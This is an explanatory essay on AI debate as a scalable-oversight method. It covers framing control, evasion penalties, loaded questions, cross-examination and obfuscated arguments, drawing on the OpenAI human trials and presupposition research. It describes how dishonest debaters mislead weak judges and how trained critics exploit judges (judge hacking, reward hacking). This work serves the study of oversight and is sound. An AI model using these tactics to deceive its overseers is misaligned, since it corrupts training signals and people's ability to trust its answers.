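# Framing control and penalties for evasion in AI debate

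## What is AI debate, and what are the two suspected failures?

AI debate is a proposed way for people or weaker AI systems to supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. In a debate, two AI systems argue about a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The verdict is then used as the reward for training the two systems.

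Such methods are needed because of how developers now train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. But if a model writes a long report on an unfamiliar branch of science, a rater who doesn't know the science can only grade how convincing the report looks. Training on those grades produces reports that look convincing. Debate adds a second expert model that is rewarded for pointing out what is wrong with the first one's work.

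### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Because one debater's gain is the other's loss, neither benefits from going easy on its opponent.

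Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. This goes on until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, rather than listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali. Irving and colleagues picture all possible arguments and counterarguments as a huge tree, and one debate as a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as a single game between two Go professionals is evidence about which opening move was better.

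The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether this is true in a particular setting was left to experiment. If it holds, a debater that lies to the judge loses to a competent opponent, and training should approach an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) in which both debaters tell the truth as persuasively as they can. Under the original rules, neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead. The honest debater defends the correct answer truthfully, the dishonest debater defends a wrong answer by whatever means persuade the judge, and the experiment tests whether the honest debater wins.

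### The complexity result and its conditions

The best-known theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class called P. If Alice may hand H a piece of evidence to check, its reach extends to NP, the questions whose answers are easy to verify once somebody has found the evidence. Now add Bob, who may reply to Alice's statement x₁ with any statement y₁ he likes. Over many rounds, Alice has a winning strategy if

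there is an x₁ such that, for every y₁, there is an x₂ such that, for every y₂, … H(question, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = yes.

When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. PSPACE includes the problem of playing Go perfectly with a turn limit.

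A weak judge can settle a dispute over how many primes there are below some enormous number. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and Bob picks again. After about as many rounds as the number has binary digits, they are left disagreeing about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and check whether that one number is prime.

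The theorem makes strong assumptions about the judge. It guarantees that a suitable judge exists for each problem in PSPACE, but a hurried person or a small language model may not be that judge. It also assumes that H applies its procedure without error, however confident the losing side sounds. Irving and colleagues offered the result as an analogy and treated whether people judge well enough as an empirical question.

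Bob must also always know which half contains the lie. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that finding a flawed subclaim may take far more computation than producing the subclaims did. This doesn't matter if both debaters have unlimited computing power, as the theorem assumes, but it is a serious obstacle for real debaters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, had raised the similar objection that the original framework needs an honest side able to simulate AI systems for exponentially many steps.

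The theorem also assumes that both sides already know the judge's standards, whereas debaters in training have to learn them from verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, modelled this learning problem. They constructed cases in which the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a faultless judge, but k faulty verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, k faulty labels add roughly k mistakes plus a smaller term. These are worst cases, so they don't predict a typical training run, but they show that a judge who rarely errs can still produce a debater that errs often.

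### Training, advice and the lone consultant

"Debate" has two uses. In the 2018 proposal it is a training method, and after training the system can answer without debating. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on mathematics. The model wrote a solution in one role and criticised it in another. A weaker model, which the training did not change, acted as judge and voted eight times on the result. If six votes favoured the solution, its writer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The method brought gains, but the researchers had to cap the length of the critiques to stop critics from exploiting the judge.

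The other use of debate is to help someone decide now. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, showed people AI debates about COVID-19 and measured how well they then judged the claims. A reader who falls for a misleading argument in this setting gets one question wrong, but in training the same mistake rewards the debater and makes it more likely to use that argument again.

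To test whether an opponent adds anything, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline. The consultant defends the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes consultancy as a simplified version of the oversight in RLHF, where the supervisor also hears no competing case.

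The 2023 experiments used both people and AI systems as experts. When the experts were people, judges were 84% accurate after debates and 74% accurate after consultancies. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews later work with language models, in which judges sided more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

A consultant argues unopposed and can decide which issues should settle the question. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in the 2023 human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent should solve this problem by presenting that evidence to the judge. But if one debater can control how the judge thinks about the question, the opponent makes no difference and the debate starts to work like a consultancy.

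### Frames and loaded questions

A frame is a way of breaking down and describing a question that determines what counts as relevant to the answer. A debater has framing control when they get the judge to decide the question within their frame. A presupposition is something that a sentence or question takes for granted without asserting it. A loaded question is one where every direct answer accepts a false or disputed presupposition.

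An invented case shows how these fit together. A judge has to decide which of two hospitals is the safer place for a heart operation. Each operated on 1,000 people last year, with these deaths:

| Patients | Northside | Southside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 9 of 900 (1%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| High-risk | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| All | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) | 41 of 1,000 (4.1%) |

If patients within each group are alike, Southside is the right answer, because a patient of either kind is half as likely to die there. Its overall figure is worse because it takes most of the high-risk cases.

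The judge has not seen the table. The dishonest debater, defending Northside, opens by saying that safety in surgery means patients leaving alive, so the judge should compare the share of patients who die, which is 1.9% at Northside and 4.1% at Southside. Both figures are correct. It then asks why Southside's surgeons lose patients whom Northside's would have saved. The honest debater replies that it can't explain something that doesn't happen, and that Southside's patients are sicker to begin with. The dishonest debater tells the judge that it asked a plain question and got no answer. The judge, with the two percentages still in mind, rules for Northside and says the honest debater was evasive.

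The honest debater made a legitimate refusal: it declined to answer a question as asked because the premise was false, and said so. Evasion, or dodging, means avoiding a fair question in order to hide a weakness. The dishonest debater would have evaded if it had changed the subject when asked for the death rate among high-risk patients. The evasion penalty is the credibility a debater loses with the judge for not answering as asked, whether or not the refusal was legitimate. A penalty that applied only to dodging would be useful.

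Judges have good reason to want answers. In the one experiment Irving and colleagues reported, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. With four pixels, the honest side won 85.2% of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance. It won only 59.7% when the liar didn't have to name a digit and any wrong guess by the judge counted as the liar's win. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano list evasiveness among the tactics dishonest debaters used in early trials with people. One remedy is cross-examination, a rule that lets one side question the other and show the answers to the judge.

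A legitimate refusal and a dodge can look the same to the judge, who in both cases hears no direct answer and then a change of subject. To tell them apart, the judge has to know whether the question's premise is true, which is exactly what the debaters dispute in the hospital case.

Framing control and the evasion penalty also reinforce each other here. Once the judge accepts that the comparison is about the share of patients who die, it seems natural to ask why Southside loses more of them, and refusing to answer seems evasive. If the honest debater had first persuaded the judge to compare patients who were equally ill, the same question would have sounded absurd. So the debater who sets the frame also decides which questions look fair. The penalty in turn strengthens the frame, because an honest debater trying to avoid it may suggest that Southside's equipment is old, and offering a reason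 concedes that there was something to explain.

### The assumptions under attack

Framing control undermines the assumption that a debate reaches the flaw in the false argument. In the prime-counting game, the two halves clearly add up to the whole, so if the total is false, at least one half must be false too, and Bob can find it. Li and colleagues build the same safeguard into their more general model. All parties agree at the start on a rule for combining subclaims, people can easily check that the rule is sound, and a debater whose breakdown fails the check loses at once. The hospital debate has no such rule. Its flaw is in the step from two true death rates to the word "safer", so however closely the debaters examine the 1.9%, they will only find that Northside's records confirm it.

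The 2018 game allows the honest debater to attack that step, and a patient judge might well follow the argument. Framing control therefore works only if something else also goes wrong. The judge may be too committed to the frame to reconsider it, or the honest debater may have used up its few short statements arguing within it.

The evasion penalty threatens the assumption that the judge rewards honest moves. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, stated this assumption explicitly in its 2025 sketch of a safety case for debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Under "good human input", the sketch requires human judgements to reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions judges face.

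Irving and colleagues had already considered a case similar to legitimate refusal, in which a debater admits ignorance. They wanted judges to reward a debater that successfully argues its ignorance is justified, but warned that debate would be useless if pleading ignorance always won. A rule that rewards refusing false premises would need the same balance. They also wanted a debater to be able to win by exposing one flaw in its opponent's case, even if it left other points unanswered. Competitive debaters lose credit for unanswered points, and Irving and colleagues thought human judges might find the difference unintuitive. A judge who scores by the competitive rule will mark down an honest debater for focusing on one flaw, as the method requires.

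Either failure would be a case of judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors rather than by being right. Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, describes the general mechanism as debaters steering arguments towards the judge's cognitive blind spots. An honest debater can choose a frame too, and a dishonest one also loses credit when a judge catches it dodging, so debate is in danger only if the dishonest side gains more on balance. There is some reason to expect that it would, because it can pick whichever frame makes the wrong answer look right, while the honest side has to keep to frames that fit the facts. But a misleading frame leaves out relevant facts, which the opponent has a strong incentive to point out.

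## Have debaters seized the framing or dodged questions in practice?

Debaters have done both in trials, although they were people and the researchers published almost no figures. In 2019 and 2020, a small team at OpenAI tried out Irving and colleagues' debate proposal with people playing the two AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the trials of late 2019, and Barnes and Christiano continue the account to December 2020. Dishonest debaters often avoided precise answers and often took control of the terms of the discussion. The team then spent about a year writing rules to prevent both tactics.

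### The physics debates

People who knew physics stood in for AI systems that know more than their judges. The team hoped that rules that made honesty advantageous for these experts would do the same for AI systems. If no rules worked for people, training AI systems this way would look unpromising too.

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of the concepts. In one puzzle, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted puzzles that smart, attentive judges often get wrong even though the debaters reliably know the answer. They dropped a question about slinkies because nobody on the team could explain the behavior shown in videos.

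At first the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read either nothing or a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could interact with the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

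This led the team to drop the statistical comparison and set a much stricter standard. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Everyone involved should also feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage, as the theory predicts. Barnes and colleagues became convinced that free-text debate wouldn't meet this standard. They don't say how far short it fell or how many debates they ran.

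### What dishonest debaters did

Dishonest debaters kept the debate from narrowing to the flawed step in their argument by ignoring questions, pretending to misunderstand them, or calling them too vague to answer. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating their best point in slightly different words.

In one exchange about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant, then asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for two icebergs with different densities. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater was stalling.

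A judge would have had trouble seeing that the request for clarification was a stall, because a careful, honest debater might have made it too. The clarification made no difference because floating ice doesn't change the water level when it melts, whatever its density, but a judge who knew this wouldn't have needed the debate.

The counter-question is harder to deal with because it contains no false statement. The icebergs did differ in density, and the honest debater did give the same answer for both. The question only implies that density should matter, but an honest debater who responds to it will spend the next few hundred characters on density.

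Barnes and colleagues also describe this kind of steering in general terms. One debater could gain control of how the judge framed the question, much as in the invented hospital debate. Dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in the wrong way, then filled in the breakdown with claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. Debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater had built a compelling case of this kind and the honest debater could only attack it than when the roles were reversed.

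The trials are good evidence that people can use these tactics, but not of how often the tactics succeed. The researchers knew who was defending the wrong answer, so they could recognise a dodge. But they were looking for failures. They ran debates, fixed whatever went wrong, and preferred questions that were "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", so a tactic that turned up often could be much rarer in an ordinary sample of questions. Barnes told Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had been doing. Neither report counts cases where a judge takes an honest debater's refusal for a dodge.

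### The iceberg

The iceberg puzzle shows how a misleading argument can survive questioning. In the book, three icebergs float in baths full to the brim. One contains an air bubble, one unfrozen water, and one a railway spike. In the physics forum post *icebergs in baths what happens to water level*, a reader called neorich gives the book's answer for the air bubble, which is that the level stays the same.

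This is because a floating object displaces its own weight of water. Walorski's *If you had an iceberg in a bathtub and it melted* applies this rule to ordinary ice. Suppose the iceberg consists of one litre of ice, weighing 917 grams, and half a litre of air, weighing almost nothing. It displaces 917 millilitres of water. When the ice melts, it becomes 917 grams of water, which takes up exactly the volume that the iceberg displaced.

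In the OpenAI debates, a dishonest debater argued that the bath overflows. Once the air gets out, the debater said, the iceberg floats lower, so its displacement goes up and water spills over the edge. To see what is wrong with this, suppose that the whole bubble lies below the waterline and that water fills the cavity when the air escapes:

| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After |
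| --- | --- | --- |
| Ice | 417 ml | 917 ml |
| Air | 500 ml | 0 ml |
| Total displacement | 917 ml | 917 ml |

The iceberg does float lower, and much more of the ice is now under water. But the bath overflows only if the total goes up, and the total hasn't changed.

The debater claims that the iceberg's displacement increases and that, if it does, the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means just the ice, the first claim is true but the second is false. If it means the whole object, including the air, the second claim is true but the first is false. The debater switches between these meanings depending on which claim the opponent attacks. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which somebody makes a bold claim and, when challenged, pretends to have meant a more modest one.

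An honest debater can explain the switch, but only in a few hundred characters and to a judge who may never have thought about buoyancy. In practice, this didn't work reliably. The judge also can't rule against everyone who speaks ambiguously, because the honest debater will inevitably say ambiguous things too. Even the iceberg's "weight" could reasonably mean either the force of gravity on it or that force minus the slight upward push of the surrounding air.

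That last ambiguity misled neorich, who wasn't trying to deceive anybody. neorich's post argues that the iceberg displaces extra water to support the weight of the air in the bubble, and that this air leaves when the ice melts, so the water level must fall slightly. Each step sounds right. But the surrounding air also pushes up on the iceberg, and if the air in the bubble is as dense as the air outside, the extra push due to the bubble's volume cancels the weight of the air inside it, so the bubble doesn't affect the water level.

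The overflow argument contains a false step under any single meaning of "the iceberg", so forcing the debater to choose one will expose the error. The problem with neorich's argument is a force that nobody has mentioned, so a judge who checks the stated claims one by one may find nothing wrong, as with the two death rates in the hospital debate. The team needed different rules for these two kinds of fault.

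### Rules against evasion and framework control

The researchers introduced structured debate to remedy evasiveness. Under the rules of late 2019, each side supported its position with two to four claims totaling at most 250 characters. Each side then raised objections to the other's argument, and the other side had to concede or challenge each one, so debaters could no longer ignore an objection. A challenged objection became the subject of a new round. This step, called recursion, could repeat down to a fixed depth. The judge then ruled on the last round, which was supposed to be about one narrow claim, and whoever won that round won the debate.

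To deal with framework control, the team had both debaters write at the same time and required each to build their own case as well as attack the opponent's. This prevents a dishonest debater from setting out a misleading breakdown first and leaving the honest debater to find flaws in it. In the hospital debate, the honest side would open by comparing equally ill patients, without first answering a speech about overall death rates.

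The judge then sees two frames, but still has to choose between them. In the interview with Filan, Barnes imagined one debater arguing that a physics problem should be broken down using conservation of energy, because this approach usually gives the right answer, and the other replying that adding up the forces has worked better. Neither has a logical argument for its approach, only experience with earlier problems. The debaters can't go through all of those problems for the judge, and may not remember them in enough detail to try, so an expert can know which frame is right without being able to prove it.

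Recursion also created a new problem. A dishonest debater could make several correct claims that were misleading together, while the honest debater had to pick one of them to dispute. In the hospital debate, that would mean disputing one of two correct death rates. This choice mattered because, as Christiano explained in a reply to abramdemski (2020) in *How should AI debate be judged?*, under the 2019 rules the judge ignored the original disagreement about X once the debate had moved to a disagreement about Y. Whoever steered the debate to Y therefore largely decided what the verdict was about.

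The remedy for misleading implications was the meta-debate, which added a question to every argument about which answer was better given everything the debaters had said in the round. The honest debater could accept both death rates and use this question to argue that they don't show which hospital is safer. The 2019 rules had already allowed objections to an argument's overall structure, but the extra question gave such objections a fixed place. Of all the new rules, this one deals most directly with framing control. It depends on judges being able to follow an argument about relevance, and Barnes and Christiano don't report how often they could.

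### Better answers instead of true claims

The researchers also stopped asking the judge to decide whether a statement was true, because some statements don't fit that standard. Their example was "The King of France is bald". Like a loaded question, it presupposes something false, that France has a king, so neither "true" nor "false" seems quite right. Under the new rule, both debaters answered a question and the judge decided which answer was better. A debater could then say that France has no king and hope to beat an opponent who answered yes or no.

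Of the rules, this one leaves the most room for legitimate refusal, but "better" is a loose standard. Filan suggested asking which answer matches reality more closely. Barnes replied that an answer can fit the facts and still be unhelpful for the questioner's decision. She also accepted that deciding which answer is better soon involves the judge's preferences and ethics. In American policy debate, she said, teams sometimes argue that the judge is morally obliged to vote for them, whatever the facts of the topic. Judges who prefer direct answers could also mark down a refusal as less helpful without deciding whether the premise was true.

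Barnes and Christiano did find and correct a related penalty on honest caution. Suppose the honest debater accurately gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater will win 98% of the time. They therefore scored debaters by how much evidence the outcome provided for one over the other. With natural logarithms, the overconfident debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, when the claim is true, and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, when it is false. Over 100 such claims, the overconfident debater would on average gain about 2 and lose about 10.6. This rule protects debaters who put a number on their uncertainty, but not those who say that the question makes a false assumption.

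### Cross-examination, payments and the question-definer

The team introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy a question of up to 200 characters, and the copy has to answer using only the information the debater had at the time. It can't tell which part of its argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning.

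In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" covers the ice and air below the waterline or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If it says ice and air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks, because the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice. If several copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, questioning copies this way extends debate's reach from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time.

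People can't be copied, so the trials needed substitutes. In one version, the debaters replayed part of the debate if an answer surprised the questioner. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead. Barnes and colleagues hadn't yet tested the team version when they described it, and the replay version relied on the debaters to act in good faith.

Cross-examination is less effective against a misleading frame. The Northside debater can give the same truthful answer about the 1.9% every time. The honest debater could ask for the death rate among Northside's high-risk patients, and the Northside debater would have to admit that it is 10% or visibly dodge. This works only if the honest debater knows which fact is missing and the judge sees why it matters.

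Recursion payments stopped debaters from returning to the same question over and over. When chance decided whose choice of topic the debate would follow, a dishonest debater could do this to keep the debate from reaching anything the judge could settle. Under the new rule, a debater had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If only one debater was willing to do so, that debater chose, and if neither was, the debate ended. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can give up points several times and recover them by winning, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds a flaw.

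The question-definer was a third person who settled what the original puzzle meant, so that debates wouldn't turn into arguments about wording, which the team saw as a side effect of using textbook puzzles. The definer knew about as much physics as the judge and could read other puzzles from the book, but saw neither the debate nor the answer. Having a definer leaves debaters less room to win by redefining the puzzle, but the definer rules only on the original wording. A debater can ask a loaded question during the debate without having to put it to the definer, who might not recognise a false premise about physics anyway.

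It is hard to say how well the complete set of rules worked. Barnes and Christiano write that they improved the rules to fix the problems they found, but they don't give the share of debates that the honest side won. In August 2020 Barnes advertised for people who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception" to play against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes for the final round. The team planned to start with a small pilot and perhaps offer prizes for dishonest wins later. It also screened judges after workers from Positly, another online recruitment service, judged poorly. Judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the puzzles would still be hard for them.

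### When the honest debater has to refuse

The cross-examination rules were written with a dishonest witness in mind. Barnes and colleagues consider a debater who is asked whether a claim is true and gives a non-committal answer, such as "the claim is framed in the wrong way". But an honest debater facing a loaded question has to say much the same thing.

The consequence in this example is mild. The debater refused to accept that Southside's surgeons lose patients whom Northside's would have saved, so it can't use that claim later, because the opponent would show the judge the earlier answer. This doesn't hurt an honest debater, which has no reason to rely on a claim it refused to accept.

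In the iceberg example, by contrast, refusing to answer counts against a debater. If the dishonest debater won't say what "displacement" covers, or says that neither option is correct, the honest debater should try rephrasing the question to address the complaint. If that fails, the honest debater can show the judge the exchange as proof that the opponent is being unhelpful and evasive. Barnes and colleagues say they hope this would work, and they don't consider an honest debater in the same position.

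Now suppose the Northside debater cross-examines, and asks why Southside's surgeons lose patients whom Northside's would have saved. Rephrasing is a safeguard only when the questioner wants an answer, but this debater wants a refusal and can reword the question several times while keeping the false premise. The rules also let a debater ask a question around ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. Copies of an honest opponent that can't communicate with each other will word their refusals differently. If one explains how the patients differ and another just calls the question misleading, the Northside debater will show the judge the second.

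A good refusal can fit within the 200 characters: "They don't. Among routine patients 0.5% die here and 1% at Northside; among high-risk, 5% and 10%. Southside's total is higher because most of its patients are high-risk." This rejects the premise and gives the reason, so it is much harder to present as a dodge. The hospital case is easy, though. In the physics debates, concepts often took more text to explain than the limits allowed, and a refusal that depends on such a concept will look like a refusal without a reason.

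One reader who commented on the report by Barnes and colleagues suggested that a debater should lose outright if two copies of it answered a yes-or-no question differently. The same reader noted that a question could be so abstruse and irrelevant that two honest copies would disagree about it. Honest copies might also disagree about a loaded question. If asked whether Southside has stopped losing patients it could have saved, one may say no because Southside hasn't stopped anything, and another may say yes because Southside isn't losing any.

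The instructions to judges could make this worse. The 2019 rules told the judge that exactly one debater was trying to be as helpful as possible and to make true claims. A judge who believes this has some reason to think that a debater who gives an unhelpful-looking answer is the dishonest one. On the other hand, Christiano told abramdemski that a debater usually wins by giving arguments simple enough to support conclusively in the rounds that remain. If so, a refusal backed by a short, checkable reason should do well.

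An honest debater can also object to the premise and ask for a round about it. Under the 2019 rules this might not have helped, because the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue, as a deliberately harsh test. With recursion payments, the honest debater could give up some of its score to get the round. The same mechanism could separate legitimate refusals from dodges, although Barnes and Christiano don't propose this use. A debater who says that a question has a false premise would stake some of its score on a round about the premise, and would expect to win it back only if the objection was honest. The judge would still have to decide that round correctly, but whether Southside takes sicker patients is an easier question than which hospital is safer.

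### Obfuscated arguments

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that none of these rules solved, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a few fatal errors, without either debater knowing where the errors were. Recursion doesn't help, because the honest debater doesn't know which branch to pursue, and almost any step the judge checks will be correct.

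Barnes ran into an early case in which the two sides framed the same problem differently, while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that, ignoring friction, it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But a second argument, using Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to show that the pressure was higher in one pipe and that its water would go farther. Although Barnes was an expert and fairly sure the second argument was wrong, she couldn't find the mistake.

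Telling judges to distrust long, complicated arguments could penalise honest debaters, whose arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano sketched two honest arguments about physics puzzles and reached more than 20 separate questions in each before they had finished. A judge would often have to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at the bottom of such an argument, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

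The evidence for the problem is informal. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't robustly shown in experiments that dishonest debaters could use this tactic. They had constructed some of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone who practised would get good at it. The tactic is less obviously useful in free-text debates, because a dishonest debater can already rely on ambiguity, distraction and deliberate misreading.

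An obfuscated argument also leaves the honest debater unable to answer a fair question directly. When the opponent asks which step is wrong, the honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A judge who penalises non-answers will side with the dishonest debater. But if the judge accepts this reply, a dishonest debater can use it against any sound argument too long to check.

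## Why does a loaded question trap an honest debater?

In the hospital debate, the dishonest debater asks why Southside's surgeons lose patients whom Northside's would have saved. The question rests on the false assumption that this happens. No direct answer contradicts that assumption, and listeners tend to accept it without comment.

### How a question carries its premise

Negating a sentence or turning it into a question separates what it presupposes from what it asserts, because only the presupposition remains. "Southside has stopped losing patients it could have saved" asserts that the losses have ended and presupposes that there were some. With "hasn't" in place of "has", the sentence asserts that the losses continue, but it still presupposes that there were some. So does the question "Has Southside stopped losing patients it could have saved?", which means a debater who answers either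 yes or no concedes the losses. The plain claim "Southside loses patients it could have saved" is much easier to deal with, because the honest debater can just say no.

*Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) treats many questions as statements with a gap. A "where" question presupposes that the thing is somewhere, and a "why" question presupposes that there is a reason. The respondent is supposed to fill the gap, and by doing so accepts the rest of the statement.

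The philosopher Robert Stalnaker explained presupposition in terms of common ground, meaning whatever the people in a conversation take for granted and expect each other to take for granted. They don't have to believe all of it, as long as they go along with it for the conversation. A speaker who presupposes something acts as if it were already part of the common ground.

A remark often presupposes something its listeners haven't yet accepted. If a colleague says that she has to collect her sister from the airport, a listener who had never heard of the sister will assume that she has one. Conversation would be very slow if listeners didn't do this. The philosopher David Lewis called it accommodation in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). When a remark needs a presupposition that isn't in place, listeners supply it, within certain limits, unless somebody objects.

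The linguist Kai von Fintel popularised a test for presuppositions that also shows why objecting to them is awkward. Suppose somebody asks whether Southside has stopped losing patients it could have saved. A surprised listener can reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea it was losing any!" The same reply would be odd if the speaker had announced that Southside was losing such patients, because the announcement was meant to inform the listener of that. To challenge a presupposition, the listener has to interrupt the conversation and return to something the speaker treated as settled.

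When the honest debater objects to a loaded question, its premise stays out of the common ground between the two debaters, but the judge may have already tacitly accepted it while reading the question. The honest debater then has to persuade the judge to give up a belief instead of preventing the judge from forming it.

### When is a loaded question unfair?

The textbook example of a loaded question is "Have you stopped beating your wife?" The philosopher Douglas Walton argued that the wording alone doesn't make such a question fallacious. If a man has already admitted in court that he used to beat his wife, a lawyer can fairly ask whether he has stopped. The question is a fallacy when the man has admitted no such thing and the lawyer uses it to keep him from disputing the premise, for instance by insisting on a yes or no.

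On this view, a judge has to check the debate transcript for what the respondent has already accepted. But debaters dispute almost everything that matters, so a dishonest debater could call nearly any awkward question loaded. Suppose the honest debater asks why Northside's death rate among high-risk patients is twice Southside's. This question also presupposes something, namely that the rate is twice as high. That is true, but the Northside debater hasn't conceded it and could complain that the question is unfair.

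The usual remedy is to divide the question. The honest debater first asks whether 10% of Northside's high-risk patients died, and only then asks why. This takes one extra question and leaves the Northside debater in a worse position than before. Dividing the question is much less attractive to the dishonest debater, whose first question would be "Do Southside's surgeons lose patients whom Northside's would have saved?" The honest debater can answer no and explain the difference between the patients. So a debater who refuses to divide a question when the opponent disputes its premise gives the judge some reason for suspicion.

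A judge might also want to punish the loaded question itself as a lie, but philosophers disagree about whether it can be one. *Can a Question Be a Lie?* (Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) discusses the case of Harry, who knows that John doesn't own a Mercedes but asks Rosa, "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?" Rosa has no information to the contrary, so she comes to believe that he does. The philosopher Andreas Stokke argues that Harry has misled Rosa without lying to her, because a liar has to say something they believe to be false, and Harry only presupposed that John owns a Mercedes without saying so.

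Most people seem to disagree with Stokke. Viebahn and colleagues described cases like Harry's to native English speakers, who called the questions lies even when they could choose "misleading" or "deceiving" instead. The participants distinguished clear cases of misleading from lies, so they weren't calling every kind of trickery lying. They judged the corresponding flat statements to be lies only slightly more strongly than the questions.

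A debate rule against false statements should also cover presuppositions, since otherwise a dishonest debater can move its false claims into questions. Human judges would probably find this wider rule natural. But the people in these experiments were judging speakers who believed the premise was false, while a debate judge doesn't know what the debater believes and often doesn't know whether the premise is false.

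### Do questions plant their premises?

Much of the evidence comes from eyewitness research. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. According to *Visual memory*, the average estimate was 41 miles per hour when the question used the word "smashed" and 32 when it used "contacted". "Collided", "bumped" and "hit" produced estimates in between. Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)* describes a second experiment, in which 50 people answered a question with "smashed", 50 answered one with "hit", and 50 weren't asked about speed. A week later, people in the "smashed" group were more likely than those in the "hit" group to say they had seen broken glass, though the film had shown none.

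The cars did run into each other, so "smashed" isn't really a false premise. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) tested questions that presupposed things that weren't in the film. In one experiment, 150 students watched a video of a car accident. Half then answered a question about how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn", although the video showed no barn. The other half answered the same question without the mention of a barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first group said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of the second.

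False numbers in a question also changed what people remembered. After watching eight demonstrators disrupt a class, 20 students answered a question that mentioned "the four demonstrators" and another 20 answered one that mentioned "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, the first group remembered 6.4 demonstrators on average and the second 8.85. Only a tenth of each group repeated the number from the question, so most students weren't just recalling it.

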